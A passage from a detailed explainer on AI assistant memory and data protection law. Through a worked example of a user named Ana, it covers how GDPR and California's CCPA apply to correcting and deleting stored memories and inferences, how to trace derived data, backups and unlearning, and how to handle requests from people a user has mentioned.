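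Unlike Ana's case, these cases raise the question of whether a model's false output is personal data that can be corrected. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that a false output counts as personal data only if it appears to be factual rather than fictional. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* went further in 2024 and called the first complaint nonsense, because a model generates a date without looking it up and so has no record to correct. But AI memory does retrieve information from a database, and the article accepted that such a complaint would make sense against a system that retrieves false information that way.

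Canadian regulators, applying their own laws, found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate means to correct their information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (May 2026). Three of the four regulators also found that OpenAI had breached accuracy rules, partly because it had never assessed how accurate ChatGPT's statements about individuals were. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

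According to CNIL, a company can correct a model in two main ways. It can fix the training data and retrain the model, which is the most effective method but can be extremely expensive, or it can filter the outputs, which leaves the data in the model. CNIL lets companies weigh the cost against the harm to the person, and accepts filters as a temporary measure until the next training run. In a separate complaint, the DPC (2026) reported a modest settlement in which the company promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

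Correcting a memory record is easier at every step than correcting a model. The company can find R6 by its number, erase it without affecting anyone else and see the result the next time the assistant searches its memory. Researchers are still looking for reliable ways to trace what one person's data changed in a model.

CNIL also warns that people can blame the model for a mistake that comes from another part of the system. If Ana's assistant mentions bipolar disorder after the correction, the company should repeat the conversation with memory and chat search switched off. If the mistake disappears, a copy of the error probably remains in her stored data. If it doesn't, the model is probably inferring the disorder again from what she has just typed, and the company needs to change how the assistant answers.

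## Deleting facts and everything derived from them

Instead of asking for a correction, Ana could ask the company to delete R6 or everything it holds about her. Suppose she makes this request in January 2027, after reading the company's reply but before anyone has corrected the record, when all 14 items are still in the store. A deletion request can cover accurate records as well as false ones, but both laws limit what people can have deleted.

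### When the GDPR requires erasure

Article 17(1) of the GDPR lists six grounds for erasure, and a person needs only one of them. Ana's records fall under several.

| Ground | Where it applies in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| the company no longer needs the data for its purpose | R1, which neither lesson planning nor scheduling needs, and R3 once Rui goes home |
| the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis | nowhere, because the company never asked for her consent |
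| the person successfully objects | R2 and R4 |
| the company processed the data unlawfully | R5 and R6, which are health data kept without explicit consent |
| EU or national law requires erasure | nowhere, unless a law or an order under it says so |
| an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | nowhere, but it could help a former pupil who used an assistant at 14 |

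If Ana had given explicit consent for the assistant to remember health information and then withdrew it, the company would have no realistic legal basis for keeping R5. For ordinary facts, a company might claim after a withdrawal that it had legitimate interests all along. European regulators reject this switch in their guidelines on consent, because a company has to choose its legal basis before it collects the data.

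The company relies on legitimate interests for R2 and R4, so Ana would object under Article 21. She has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, for example that the assistant invented a diagnosis and she no longer trusts it with information about her job and weekly routine. The company must then stop using the records unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the records for legal claims. While it decides, she can require it to restrict its use of the records under Article 18.

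The company would probably lose this argument, because its interest is in giving Ana more helpful answers and she has said she doesn't want them. If it used her records for direct marketing, she could object without giving a reason, and the company would have to stop that use whatever its own interests were.

#### What the company may keep

Article 17(3) has exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each exception covers only the data the company needs for that purpose. If Ana paid for the assistant, tax law may require the company to keep her invoices, but it doesn't require the company to keep R2. If she threatened to sue over advice from session 5, the company could keep that transcript for its defence, but it would need a separate reason to keep the other four transcripts.

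Article 19's duty to tell recipients applies to erasure as well as correction. Article 17(2) adds a duty for data that the company has made public. If the company had published one of her chats on a page that search engines copied, it would have to take reasonable steps to tell their operators that she wants the links and copies erased.

### What California requires

A Californian doesn't need a ground for deletion. Once the business has verified who is asking, section 1798.105 of the CCPA requires it to delete the information unless an exception applies. The California Privacy Protection Agency gives businesses three ways to comply in section 7022 of its regulations:

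- erase the information permanently and completely from existing systems, other than archives and backups;
- deidentify it, so that nobody could reasonably link it to the consumer;
- aggregate it into information about a group.

A business could keep a count of how many users asked for lesson plans last month. It couldn't deidentify Ana's profile just by removing her name, because her town, job, house guest and appointment could be enough to single her out.

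The business must also tell its service providers to delete the information they hold for it, and those providers must pass the instruction on to their own suppliers. It must notify any third party it sold the information to or shared it with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, in which case it must give the consumer enough facts to understand why. A business may let people delete only their memories or only their chats if it also offers a single option to delete everything.

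The exceptions are in the text of Senate Bill 923 (SB 923), a recent amendment to the CCPA published by CalMatters (2026). A business may keep information that it reasonably needs to:

- complete a transaction or provide a service that the consumer requested or would reasonably anticipate;
- help ensure security and integrity;
- find and repair faults in existing functions;
- exercise free speech or another legal right, or protect another consumer's free speech;
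- comply with California's law on government access to electronic communications;
- carry out certain public or peer-reviewed research, if the consumer gave informed consent and deletion would seriously impair the work;
- use the information internally in ways the consumer would expect;
- comply with a legal obligation.

An AI company would find it hard to argue that personalisation is an internal use its customers expect when a customer has just asked it to delete its memories of her. The exceptions for security and faults can justify keeping some log entries for a time, but not leaving "has bipolar disorder" in the memory store.

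A business that relies on an exception has to explain it to the consumer and delete everything the exception doesn't cover. It can use the remaining data only for the purpose the exception allows, so it can't create new memories from a log it kept for security.

### Whether a business "collected" its own inference

Until 31 December 2026, California's deletion right applies only to information that a business "has collected from the consumer", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*. This clearly covers Ana's question about lithium, but whether it covers R6 is much less clear, because the business's own software wrote R6.

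The best argument for excluding inferences from the right to delete comes from the attorney general's opinion that gave consumers the right to see them. Bonta and Lee based that conclusion mainly on the word "about" in the right to know. If "about" makes the right to know broader, "from" presumably makes the right to delete narrower. The opinion doesn't decide whether the right to delete covers inferences, but its list of consumers' rights describes deletion as covering what a business collects "from them".

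But R6 exists only because Ana typed a question. If a business could delete the question and keep the diagnosis, deletion would leave her worse off, because it would remove the evidence that the diagnosis was a bad guess. An article on JD Supra acknowledged that the opinion doesn't address deletion but said the same reasoning should apply. Blanke (2022), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, also assumed that deletion requests would cover inferences. Neither resolves the difficulty raised by the word "from". A lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit more cautiously called this part of the opinion unclear.

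The regulations don't settle the matter either, because section 7022 refers to "personal information" without mentioning inferences. The rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, do mention them. In a draft of those rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) included inferences in the information that brokers must delete, and LexBlog describes the same requirement in section 7613. This could mean that the agency thinks people should be able to delete inferences, or that it would have mentioned them in section 7022 if it had meant to include them. Either way, the broker rules implement a different law and exclude information that a company collects directly from its own users, so they wouldn't cover R6.

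The narrow reading of the old wording is stronger, though it produces a poor result. Until the new year, a correction request remains the safer way for a Californian to remove a false inference.

#### The change on 1 January 2027

SB 923 extends the deletion right to information collected "from or about" the consumer. Governor Newsom signed it on 27 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). If Ana lived in California and made her request later in January, she could rely on the new wording.

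Lawmakers were mainly concerned about information that businesses buy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) describes a retailer that takes basic details from a customer, then buys demographic data and purchase histories to build a richer profile. Under the old wording, the retailer could keep everything it had bought. Though lawmakers focused less on inferences that a business makes itself, the new text uses the same word, "about", that Bonta and Lee interpreted to include them. R6 should therefore fall within the right from January.

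A business could still object that it creates inferences and doesn't "collect" them, because the CCPA's definition of collecting mentions buying, gathering, receiving and observing, but not inferring. Bonta and Lee rejected this kind of argument about the right to know, and it would be odd for "collected about" to have a different meaning when a consumer asks to delete an inference than when she asks to see it.

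Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, proposed letting a business comply by stopping processing of the information for most purposes instead of deleting it. For an AI memory, this could have meant hiding R6 from the assistant while leaving it in the database. The committee rejected the proposal because voters had approved separate rights to delete information and to stop its sale.

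The new law lets a business that got information from another source keep a record of the request and the minimum data needed to make sure the information stays deleted. It also requires online-only businesses to offer a web form or similar method for requests, in addition to an email address.

#### The contrast with the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data "concerning" the person, whatever its source, so its wording leaves no similar gap for inferences. But Wachter and Mittelstadt, whom Blanke quotes, argued that the GDPR significantly limits people's rights over inferences, including the right to delete them. Blanke concluded that California had the strongest protection in the world against the collection of inferences.

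That may be a fair assessment of California's definition of personal information, but it doesn't fit the state's deletion right as it stood before 2027. Californians didn't need a ground for deletion but might not have been able to have inferences deleted, whereas people in the EU can have them erased if they have a ground.

### Following the lineage

Once the company knows what it must delete, it has to find everything made from that data. Lineage lets the company treat the store as a graph, with an arrow from each source to each item the system made from it. Arrows run from Ana's message in session 4 to R6, from R6 to its vector and to the summary, and from the summary to its own vector.

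Let *D* be the set of items to delete, and *S(x)* the direct sources of a derived item *x*. If every source in *S(x)* is in *D*, the company adds *x* to *D*. Otherwise, if any source is in *D* or has been rebuilt, it rebuilds *x* from the remaining sources, *S(x)* minus *D*. If neither applies, it leaves *x* alone. The company works from sources towards derived items, so it has dealt with every source of an item before it reaches the item.

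The full procedure has eight steps:

1. **Mark the source.** Put the requested items in *D*, and stop searches and background processes from using them.
2. **Find all descendants.** Follow every arrow until there are no more copies to find.
3. **Delete descendants that have no other source.** A vector made only from R6 goes with R6.
4. **Rebuild mixed items.** Write a new summary from the remaining records, without showing the model the old one. Then replace anything made from the old summary.
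5. **Clear caches and indexes.** Remove saved answers, keyword entries and links to the deleted items.
6. **Notify processors and other recipients.** Send each one the identifiers it needs to find its copies.
7. **Block re-extraction.** Prevent the software from writing the same record again from material that the company is keeping.
8. **Keep a minimal receipt.** Record what the company did, but not what the deleted items said.

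The third step can go wrong if the assistant's own words count as an independent source. Suppose the assistant mentions bipolar disorder in session 5, and the system then saves a seventh record, "manages a mood disorder". The new record seems to come from session 5, so it would survive the deletion of R6. To catch it, the system must record in the lineage which memories were in the prompt for each reply. But this risks deleting too much, because R6 was in the prompt for all of session 5 and most of that lesson plan had nothing to do with it. Someone may have to check the doubtful cases.

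Some deletions will also fail because a supplier is offline or a database is busy. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for AI developers, recommends that the system keep retrying and that repeated commands have no further effect. The user should get a receipt only after every downstream system has confirmed the deletion. In Navaie's example of a travel assistant, the search for data to delete also covers partner tools and analytics, which are easy to forget. Navaie acknowledges that these measures add computing and storage costs but doesn't estimate them.

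The list of suppliers also needs regular checking, because a deletion command that worked last year may no longer reach every copy. The AEPD warns that services in an agent system often develop independently, with different contracts and changing interfaces, even when they come from one provider.

A memory product can make part of this easier. Mem0's *What Makes AI Memory Deletable for GDPR Requests?* (2026) recommends filing memories under a stable user number and previewing a deletion before running it. Mem0 is promoting its own product, but it also warns customers that besides deleting the memories, they have to deal with related databases, backups and processors.

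### Deleting one record, then the whole profile

Applying the procedure to R6 alone affects four of Ana's 14 items. Applying it to the whole profile removes all 14 items, the transcripts, and most or all of what the logs contain about her.

| Place | Delete R6 alone | Delete the whole profile |
|---|---|---|
| R6 and its vector | erase both | erase both |
| Summary and its vector | rebuild both from R1 to R5 | erase both |
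| R1 to R5 and their five vectors | leave all ten | erase all ten |
| Five transcripts | remove copies of the diagnosis, but keep Ana's messages | erase all five |
| Logs | replace the text of R6 with its record number | erase them, apart from entries covered by an exception |
| Suppliers | erase their copies of R6 | erase everything they hold about Ana for the company |
| Items left in the store | 12 | none |

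The first run starts in the middle of the graph and leaves Ana's question about lithium in the transcript, so the company needs the seventh step to stop the software from making the same inference again. If she had asked the company to delete session 4 instead, the run would have started further back and changed six items. It would have removed R5, R6 and their vectors, and rebuilt the summary and its vector.

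The second run starts from the five transcripts. Each record comes from one transcript, and everything else in the store comes from the records, so there is nothing to rebuild.

Deciding what to delete from the logs takes more judgement. The company may have a good security reason to keep login times for the normal 90 days, but it hardly needs the text of Ana's prompts for that. It should delete the text and keep the rest out of the memory system.

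If memory stays on after Ana's profile is deleted, her next chat will start a new one, and a connected mailbox could bring back some of the old facts. The company should tell her this and offer to turn memory off at the same time.

The receipt for the first run could be as short as this:

> We received request 5521 on 18 January 2027. We erased one record and one vector, rebuilt one summary and one vector, and removed copies from transcripts and logs. Halden Cloud confirmed on 20 January and Verrin AI on 21 January. Backup copies expire on 19 February.

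It is still personal data, even though it doesn't mention an illness, because the company can link the request number to Ana. The company can justify keeping it for a limited time to prove that it complied. In California, a business must keep records of requests for at least 24 months and tell the consumer that it is doing so.

### Where deletion fails

#### Deleting the memory but not the chat

If a user deletes only R6, the software can infer the diagnosis again from the conversation. Deleting only the conversation leaves the false record in use and removes the question that would explain it. This second mistake is easy to make because memories in both ChatGPT and Claude can outlast the chats they came from.

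A company can reduce the confusion by asking "Delete the memories from this chat too?" whenever someone deletes a conversation. To do this, it needs lineage records that show which memories came from the chat and which of those also have another source.

#### Summaries without lineage

If a summary has no list of sources, the company can't tell whether a particular record influenced it, and a word search can miss anything the model has reworded.

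The safe solution is to discard the summary and write a new one from the remaining records. This takes computing time and may lose useful details, especially if the system has already deleted the older conversations it summarized. The same applies to memories assembled in the background from many chats. A company that can't trace them to their source chats may have to rebuild a user's whole memory to remove one fact.

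#### Vectors marked as deleted

Many vector indexes link each vector to similar ones so that a search can move quickly from one to the next. Removing a vector breaks those links, so the software often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of search results. The vector's numbers then stay on the disk until the software rebuilds that part of the index.

Some systems start a rebuild only after a certain share of the index has been marked as deleted, which could take months if deletions are rare. Hiding a vector doesn't meet California's requirement to erase information permanently and completely, and under the GDPR a company that still stores the vector is still processing it. The stored vector might also reveal what R6 contained. The company should trigger the rebuild itself and wait for it to finish before issuing a receipt.

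#### Backups

Suppose the company makes a backup on 15 January, deletes R6 on 20 January and restores the backup after a fault on 25 January. The restore puts R6 back in the live store without any mistake that Ana could see.

The CCPA regulations allow the same delay for deleting data in backups as for correcting it. The GDPR has no equivalent rule. A company could probably defend a backup that it overwrites every 30 days and uses only for emergencies, but a permanent archive would be much harder to defend.

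Navaie recommends repeating the deletions whenever a company restores a backup. The list of deleted record numbers has to be stored separately from the backup, because otherwise the restore would also bring back an old version of the list from before Ana's request. The company should also run the deletions before it reconnects the assistant, or a background process could copy R6 into a new summary first.

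Another method is to encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the user deletes everything. Every backup of that data then immediately becomes unreadable, as long as nobody breaks the encryption or has backed up the key. This method doesn't help with a request to delete R6 alone, unless the company uses a separate key for each record.

#### Chats already used for training

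Deleting a transcript doesn't change a model already trained on it, and retraining a large language model for every request would be far too expensive.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove selected material from a finished model by adjusting the model. It can make the model much less likely to reproduce that material in response to ordinary questions, while preserving most of its other abilities. It can't yet guarantee that the material is gone.

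Two papers presented in 2025 show why. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of quantization, a common way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely. Before quantization, models that had undergone unlearning with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the weights were compressed to four bits each, they retained 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of the change.

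In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten material by giving models a little further training on loosely related text. For example, training on general information about the Harry Potter books could lead a model to reproduce passages from them again. In both papers, the researchers could identify the material and test for it. A company trying to remove Ana's chat would have a harder task, because it might not know whether the model had memorised anything from it.

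Most remarks in a single chat probably leave no recoverable trace in a model, but the company can't promise Ana that hers left none. To answer her honestly, the company would say whether it used the chat for training, which later training runs will exclude it, and whether a filter blocks her details in the meantime. It is far easier to keep memory records out of training, or to wait a few weeks before training on chats so that people can delete them first.

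### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order came in a lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that the order even covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

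The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). People who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, for instance, might be more likely to delete the conversation. But the order also covered chats about illnesses, marriages and jobs that had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI appealed the order and called it an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

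The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after OpenAI and the news organisations reached an agreement that the judge approved on 9 October. It didn't release everything:

| Data | After the agreement |
|---|---|
| new chats from 26 September 2025 | OpenAI could delete them normally again, apart from outputs of certain accounts |
| chats already preserved from most countries | OpenAI had to go on keeping them |
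| chats already preserved from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | OpenAI no longer had to keep them |

OpenAI wrote in a 22 October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding it keep a set of user data from April to September of that year. If someone outside Europe deleted a chat that June, OpenAI could therefore have kept a copy long after the general order ended.

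The CCPA allows this because a business may keep information to comply with a legal obligation. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify. A company in OpenAI's position would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, which has no such limit but applies only to data the company needs for the claim. It could more easily argue that it needs chats about newspaper articles than that it needs every deleted chat in Europe.

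A company that receives such an order should move the affected data to a separate store that the assistant and its background processes can't reach. It should also tell people that it hasn't finished deleting their data, and why. The request has to stay open in the deletion system. Otherwise, when the order ends a year later, nobody may remember that Ana's transcripts were supposed to be deleted.

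## Handling requests from people whom users have mentioned

Rui has no account with the company behind Ana's assistant, but the assistant's memory holds one record that he is staying with her and another about a medicine he takes. The GDPR and CCPA can both give him rights over this information. These rights are harder for him to use than for Ana, because he has no settings page to open and may never learn that the records exist.

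### How often memories describe other people

The most direct evidence is Garimella's count of ChatGPT memories, 5.8% of which identified someone other than the user. These memories included doctors' recommendations, colleagues' opinions of the user, and details about relatives. The users were paid to share their histories, so they don't represent ChatGPT users in general.

The true share may be higher. Software on the volunteers' own computers tried to remove names and email addresses before uploading the chats (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, 2026). An outside reader may also be unable to identify anyone from a memory such as "has a brother staying over", although the company can often work out from the account whose brother it is.

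Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified 15,555 health conversations from the same pool of users by whose health was discussed. Between 46% and 64% were about the user, depending on the country. The rest included conversations about other people and some in which it was unclear whose health was discussed. In Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria, women asked about a dependent in 6% to 11% of their health conversations, compared with 1% to 4% for men.

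*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant. According to Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026), about one in seven of the conversations about symptoms or managing a condition were on someone else's behalf, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. These figures are for conversations, not memories, but memory systems extract their records from conversations like these.

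### Finding Rui under Ana's name

Suppose the company has not yet corrected or deleted any of Ana's 14 items when Rui asks what it knows about him. A search for his account finds nothing, because the company files everything about him under Ana's user number.

Some memory systems label each record with an owner. *AIM* (2026), a research design for memory that several users share, treats the user who created a shared record as its owner. That label identifies who controls R3 but not whom R3 describes, so the company needs a second label for the people each record concerns.

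A language model could add the second label, but not reliably. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent et al., 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios in which one person was about to share information that also concerned others. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so these scores are weak evidence that the models can tell shared information from information about one person. Seven of the eight scored below 74% when they had to name the other people involved. The models date from 2024 and newer ones probably do better, but a company should still check a sample of labels by hand.

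Searching every account for "Rui" would be worse, because it would return other people with the same name and perhaps fictional characters. One memory in Dash and colleagues' study records that somebody's occupation "has been changed to a creative director", apparently because the user was inventing a character. Staff would have to read strangers' records to rule out the false matches.

Searches work better with a distinctive identifier. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint in which someone had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI said it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but had no index by person and couldn't find every mention. It found no instance of the person's address. The case concerned training data, but a memory store organized by user also lacks an index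 of the people mentioned in it, so it can't be searched for every mention of a person either.

Rui's phone number might also be in contacts that a user has uploaded. If a ChatGPT user connects their device contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, checks which contacts use its services and tells the user if others join later. A company with a feature like this should search the uploaded contacts too.

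The quickest way to find R3 is to ask Rui who might have mentioned him. Once he names Ana, the company can search her account for "Rui" and "brother", then follow the lineage to the summary, the vectors and the transcripts. This search would miss R5, which doesn't mention him.

### Checking that he is the right Rui

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't need to identify someone for its own purposes doesn't have to collect more information just to comply with the law. If it can show that it can't identify the person making a request, the rights of access, correction and erasure don't apply unless that person supplies details that identify them. The company therefore can't reject Rui's request merely because he has no account. It has to tell him, if possible, that it can't identify him, and it has to use any details he offers.

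The company has to check both who he is and whether R3 is about him. An identity card confirms only his name. If the company needs to see one, it can record that it did so without keeping a copy, which is what the European Data Protection Board advises, according to the law firm Timelex. To connect him with the record, staff could ask an open question, such as when he last stayed with his sister. They shouldn't read R3 to him and ask whether it is right.

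If Rui agrees, Ana could confirm the connection from her own account, and neither of them would have to send a document. The company shouldn't contact her without his agreement, because someone asking what an abusive former partner has said about them could be in danger if the partner found out.

Ana's former partner could also make a request to learn whether she uses the assistant and what she tells it. If the company can't verify a requester's identity, it should send the same reply whether or not it found a possible match, because even "we hold nothing we can show you" can reveal that Ana has an account.

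### What Rui may see

Most of Ana's profile has nothing to do with Rui, so the company can leave it out without weighing anyone's rights. Article 15(4) applies to the parts that concern them both.

| Item | Does it relate to Rui? | What the company sends him |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R4 | no | nothing |
| R3: her brother Rui is staying with her | yes | the record |
| R5: asked about side effects of lithium | only if a transcript or Rui himself connects him with the medicine | nothing, unless there is such a connection |
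| R6: "has bipolar disorder" | no, it is a false statement about Ana | nothing |
| Summary | in part | the words about him |
| Vectors for R3 and the summary | in part | a description of what they are for |
| Transcripts | in part | extracts about him, after weighing Ana's interests |

R6 needs particular care. The system wrote it because of Rui's medicine, so an employee could easily include it in his file. Rui would then read that his sister has an illness she doesn't have.

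The company doesn't have to send whole transcripts unless Rui needs them to exercise his rights. Even then, it may have to anonymise the parts about other people, according to Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*.

Suppose Ana had also typed that she wanted Rui to leave but was afraid to tell him. The sentence is personal data about both of them. Ana wrote it in confidence, and Rui's interest in reading it is modest because the company hasn't used it to decide anything about him. The company could withhold the sentence and tell him that it has left out a private remark. The balance would change if an employer's agent had stored Ana's claim that a colleague drinks at work, and a manager had then refused the colleague a promotion. The colleague would need to see the claim to challenge it.

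Deciding whether to name the source is harder, because Article 15 entitles Rui to any available information about where the data came from, and the source is Ana. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), Article 15(4) limits access to the data but not to accompanying information such as its source. Ana still has privacy rights of her own, so it would be sensible to apply the test used in *Pankki S* for naming bank employees. The company would normally write "another user of our assistant" and name that person only if the requester needed the name to exercise their rights.

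In this case Rui has already named Ana, and the words "her brother" would give her away in any event. The core of the reply can be short:

> Our assistant's memory contains one record about you, "her brother Rui is staying with her", and a summary that repeats it. Both come from your sister's conversations with the assistant. We use them to personalise its answers to her. We have left out information that concerns only her. You can ask us to correct or erase what we hold about you, or object to our use of it.

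### When Rui wants a record changed

If Rui has moved out, R3 is out of date and the company should erase it or add an end date. It shouldn't paste Rui's wording into Ana's memory, because her assistant would then treat his claims as facts. For example, a relative could ask for a "correction" saying that he is a qualified financial adviser, which could influence the advice she gets.

He can also object to the memory, and the company would struggle to justify keeping R3 once his visit is over. But the company can erase a memory record without deleting Ana's side of a conversation. She has her own interest in keeping what she wrote, and the exception for freedom of expression in Article 17 might support her. A reasonable compromise is to erase the extracted record, prevent the software from writing it again and leave the transcript available only to her.

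An engineer helping Ana might learn that the lithium is Rui's and change R6 to "her brother Rui has bipolar disorder". This would be the hardest mistake to undo. The new record would be as unsupported as the old one. Ana could see and dispute the original R6, but Rui would have no reason to look for the new version, and Ana might not know whether it was true.

Separate profiles help a system avoid confusing one person with another. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested an agent that dealt with more than one person in a virtual world. Given only the speaker's profile, the two models responded about the wrong person on 29.8% and 28.8% of turns. Adding the other person's profile reduced these rates to 6.5% and 8.6%.

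The second profile also gave the agent more to disclose. When asked 80 questions about things the other person had never said aloud, one model disclosed the answer 47.5% of the time. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud reduced this to 24.4%. A stricter confidentiality rule reduced it to 8.8%, but the agent then answered only 20.5% of questions about facts already public, down from 75.0%. Creating a profile of Rui to protect Ana from mistakes would therefore expose him to new ones, while erasing R6 avoids both problems.

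### Telling people who never asked

Rui can make a request only if he suspects the records exist. Article 14 of the GDPR addresses this by requiring a company that gets personal data from someone else to inform the person the data is about. The notice must include the purposes, the kinds of data and the source, and the company must normally send it within a month.

Individually notifying people mentioned in AI memory would often be impractical or harmful. The company doesn't have Rui's address, and asking Ana for it would mean collecting more data about him. Telling him that somebody had discussed his medicine would also expose a private conversation.

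Article 14(5) has four exceptions:

- The person already has the information.
- Notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing.
- EU or national law expressly requires the company to obtain or disclose the data, and protects the person's interests.
- The data must stay confidential under a legal duty of professional secrecy.

For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is the one for impossible or disproportionate effort. The company must still protect people's interests, including by publishing the information. A privacy policy written only for users won't do this well. OpenAI's European policy, for example, describes memory as details "you've shared". A better notice would have a heading such as "If someone has told our assistant about you", explain what the company stores and give a contact address that people can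 use without an account.

The GDPR's preamble mentions the number of people affected as a factor in judging whether notifying them would take too much effort. This is awkward because a company that stores data about more non-users can more easily argue that it can't notify them. A company that makes this argument should have to show that it extracts as little about them as possible.

### A consumer service, an employer or Ana's own computer

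In a consumer service, the provider has to answer Rui's request because the household exemption that covers Ana doesn't cover the provider. The provider will usually know less about him than about any of its customers.

If Ana uses her school's agent, the school must answer requests from the people she mentions. It can easily identify colleagues and pupils from its own registers, so it can contact them directly and will rarely be able to rely on Article 11. The AEPD says that an organisation that sends personal data to another company's generative AI service must inform the people the data is about as well as the users. The school doesn't need notes about Rui's stay or his medicine, so it should erase them rather than build a procedure for keeping them.

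Patients talk to a clinic's AI agent about their families. If a patient says that her husband drinks heavily, the duty of professional secrecy may prevent the clinic from telling him about the record.

If Ana keeps the memory in a folder on her own computer and no company receives it, Rui can only ask her. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic agents, though it notes that they may also raise compliance questions.

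### California gives the business more room to refuse

Rui counts as a consumer if he lives in California, even if he has never used the assistant. The three main rights differ in how they apply to information that came from Ana.

| Right | Does it reach what Ana said about Rui? |
|---|---|
| Know | yes, because it covers information collected about him |
| Correct | yes, because it covers information the business maintains about him |
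| Delete | no until 31 December 2026; yes from 1 January 2027, when the wording changes |

Section 1798.145(k) of the *California Consumer Privacy Act* limits all three. A person's request for specific pieces of information, correction or deletion doesn't extend to information that "belongs to, or the business maintains on behalf of, another natural person". The business also doesn't have to look for other people who might have rights in the information, or act when people dispute who has those rights. If Rui wants R3 deleted and Ana wants to keep it, a Californian business may not have to do anything.

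The strength of this defence depends on what the business does with the record. It could plausibly say that it stores Ana's transcripts, and memories she asked it to save, on her behalf. The defence would be weaker for records that its software created without asking, and weaker still if the business used those records to train models or choose advertisements.

The CCPA has a rule similar to Article 11, under which a business doesn't have to keep information in identifiable form just to match requests to it. Verification is another obstacle, because R3 contains Rui's name, his relationship to Ana and where he is staying, and anyone who knows the family could supply all three.

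Ana's identity is easier to protect in California, because Rui is entitled to know only the categories of sources. The California Privacy Protection Agency requires a business to describe these categories clearly enough to show what type of person or entity supplied the information, so "another user of the assistant" should be acceptable. The agency defines the notice at collection as one given when a business collects information *from* the consumer, so Rui wouldn't normally receive one for something Ana said.

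### OpenAI's removal form

Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that information may qualify for removal if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The applicant must provide the details that appear, links to chats containing them, detailed reasons for the request, a contact email and proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID.

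OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers factors such as the person's role in public life, the sensitivity and age of the information, and whether the person was a child at the time. It assesses accuracy from the evidence supplied and says it can't independently investigate disputed facts.

This procedure works for false statements that ChatGPT makes about a person to anyone who asks. OpenAI attributes such answers to information repeated on the public internet, or to a web search. Its help page doesn't mention facts stored in another user's memory, and several parts of the form don't work well for such facts. Rui can't link to Ana's private chats. If he types his own name into ChatGPT, he won't see R3, because the system retrieves it only for Ana.

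Even a successful request might not remove such a record. OpenAI promises to keep the information out of responses, which it could do with a filter while leaving the memory in the database. A filter on Rui's name might also stop Ana from getting help with a birthday message to her brother.

A person in Rui's position in Europe would do better to send a general access or erasure request through OpenAI's privacy portal or to its email address for data requests. He should specify that he means information in another person's saved memories and chats, and identify the account if he safely can. OpenAI's European policy offers these channels to people who can't exercise their rights through an account, but doesn't explain how the company would search another user's memory.

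### A user's notes or a company's files

One view is that R3 belongs to Ana, much as a diary entry would. Rui told her his plans, she wrote them down, and she needs somewhere to think about her family without giving them a right to read what she writes. If a company searched users' conversations for every stranger who asked, it would damage those users' privacy. California's section 1798.145(k) gives this view considerable legal support.

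Garimella takes the opposite view, pointing out that the people described never agreed to the storage and have no way of knowing about it. Garimella's sample averaged 0.92 memories about other people per user. At that rate, a service with ten million similar users would hold about nine million. Garimella goes too far in saying that these people can't request deletion and that the GDPR has no clean equivalent for their situation. Article 14 covers data obtained from somebody else, and the right to deletion in Article 17 doesn't depend on having an account. Garimella is still right about the practical problem, since few people can use a right over a record they don't know about.

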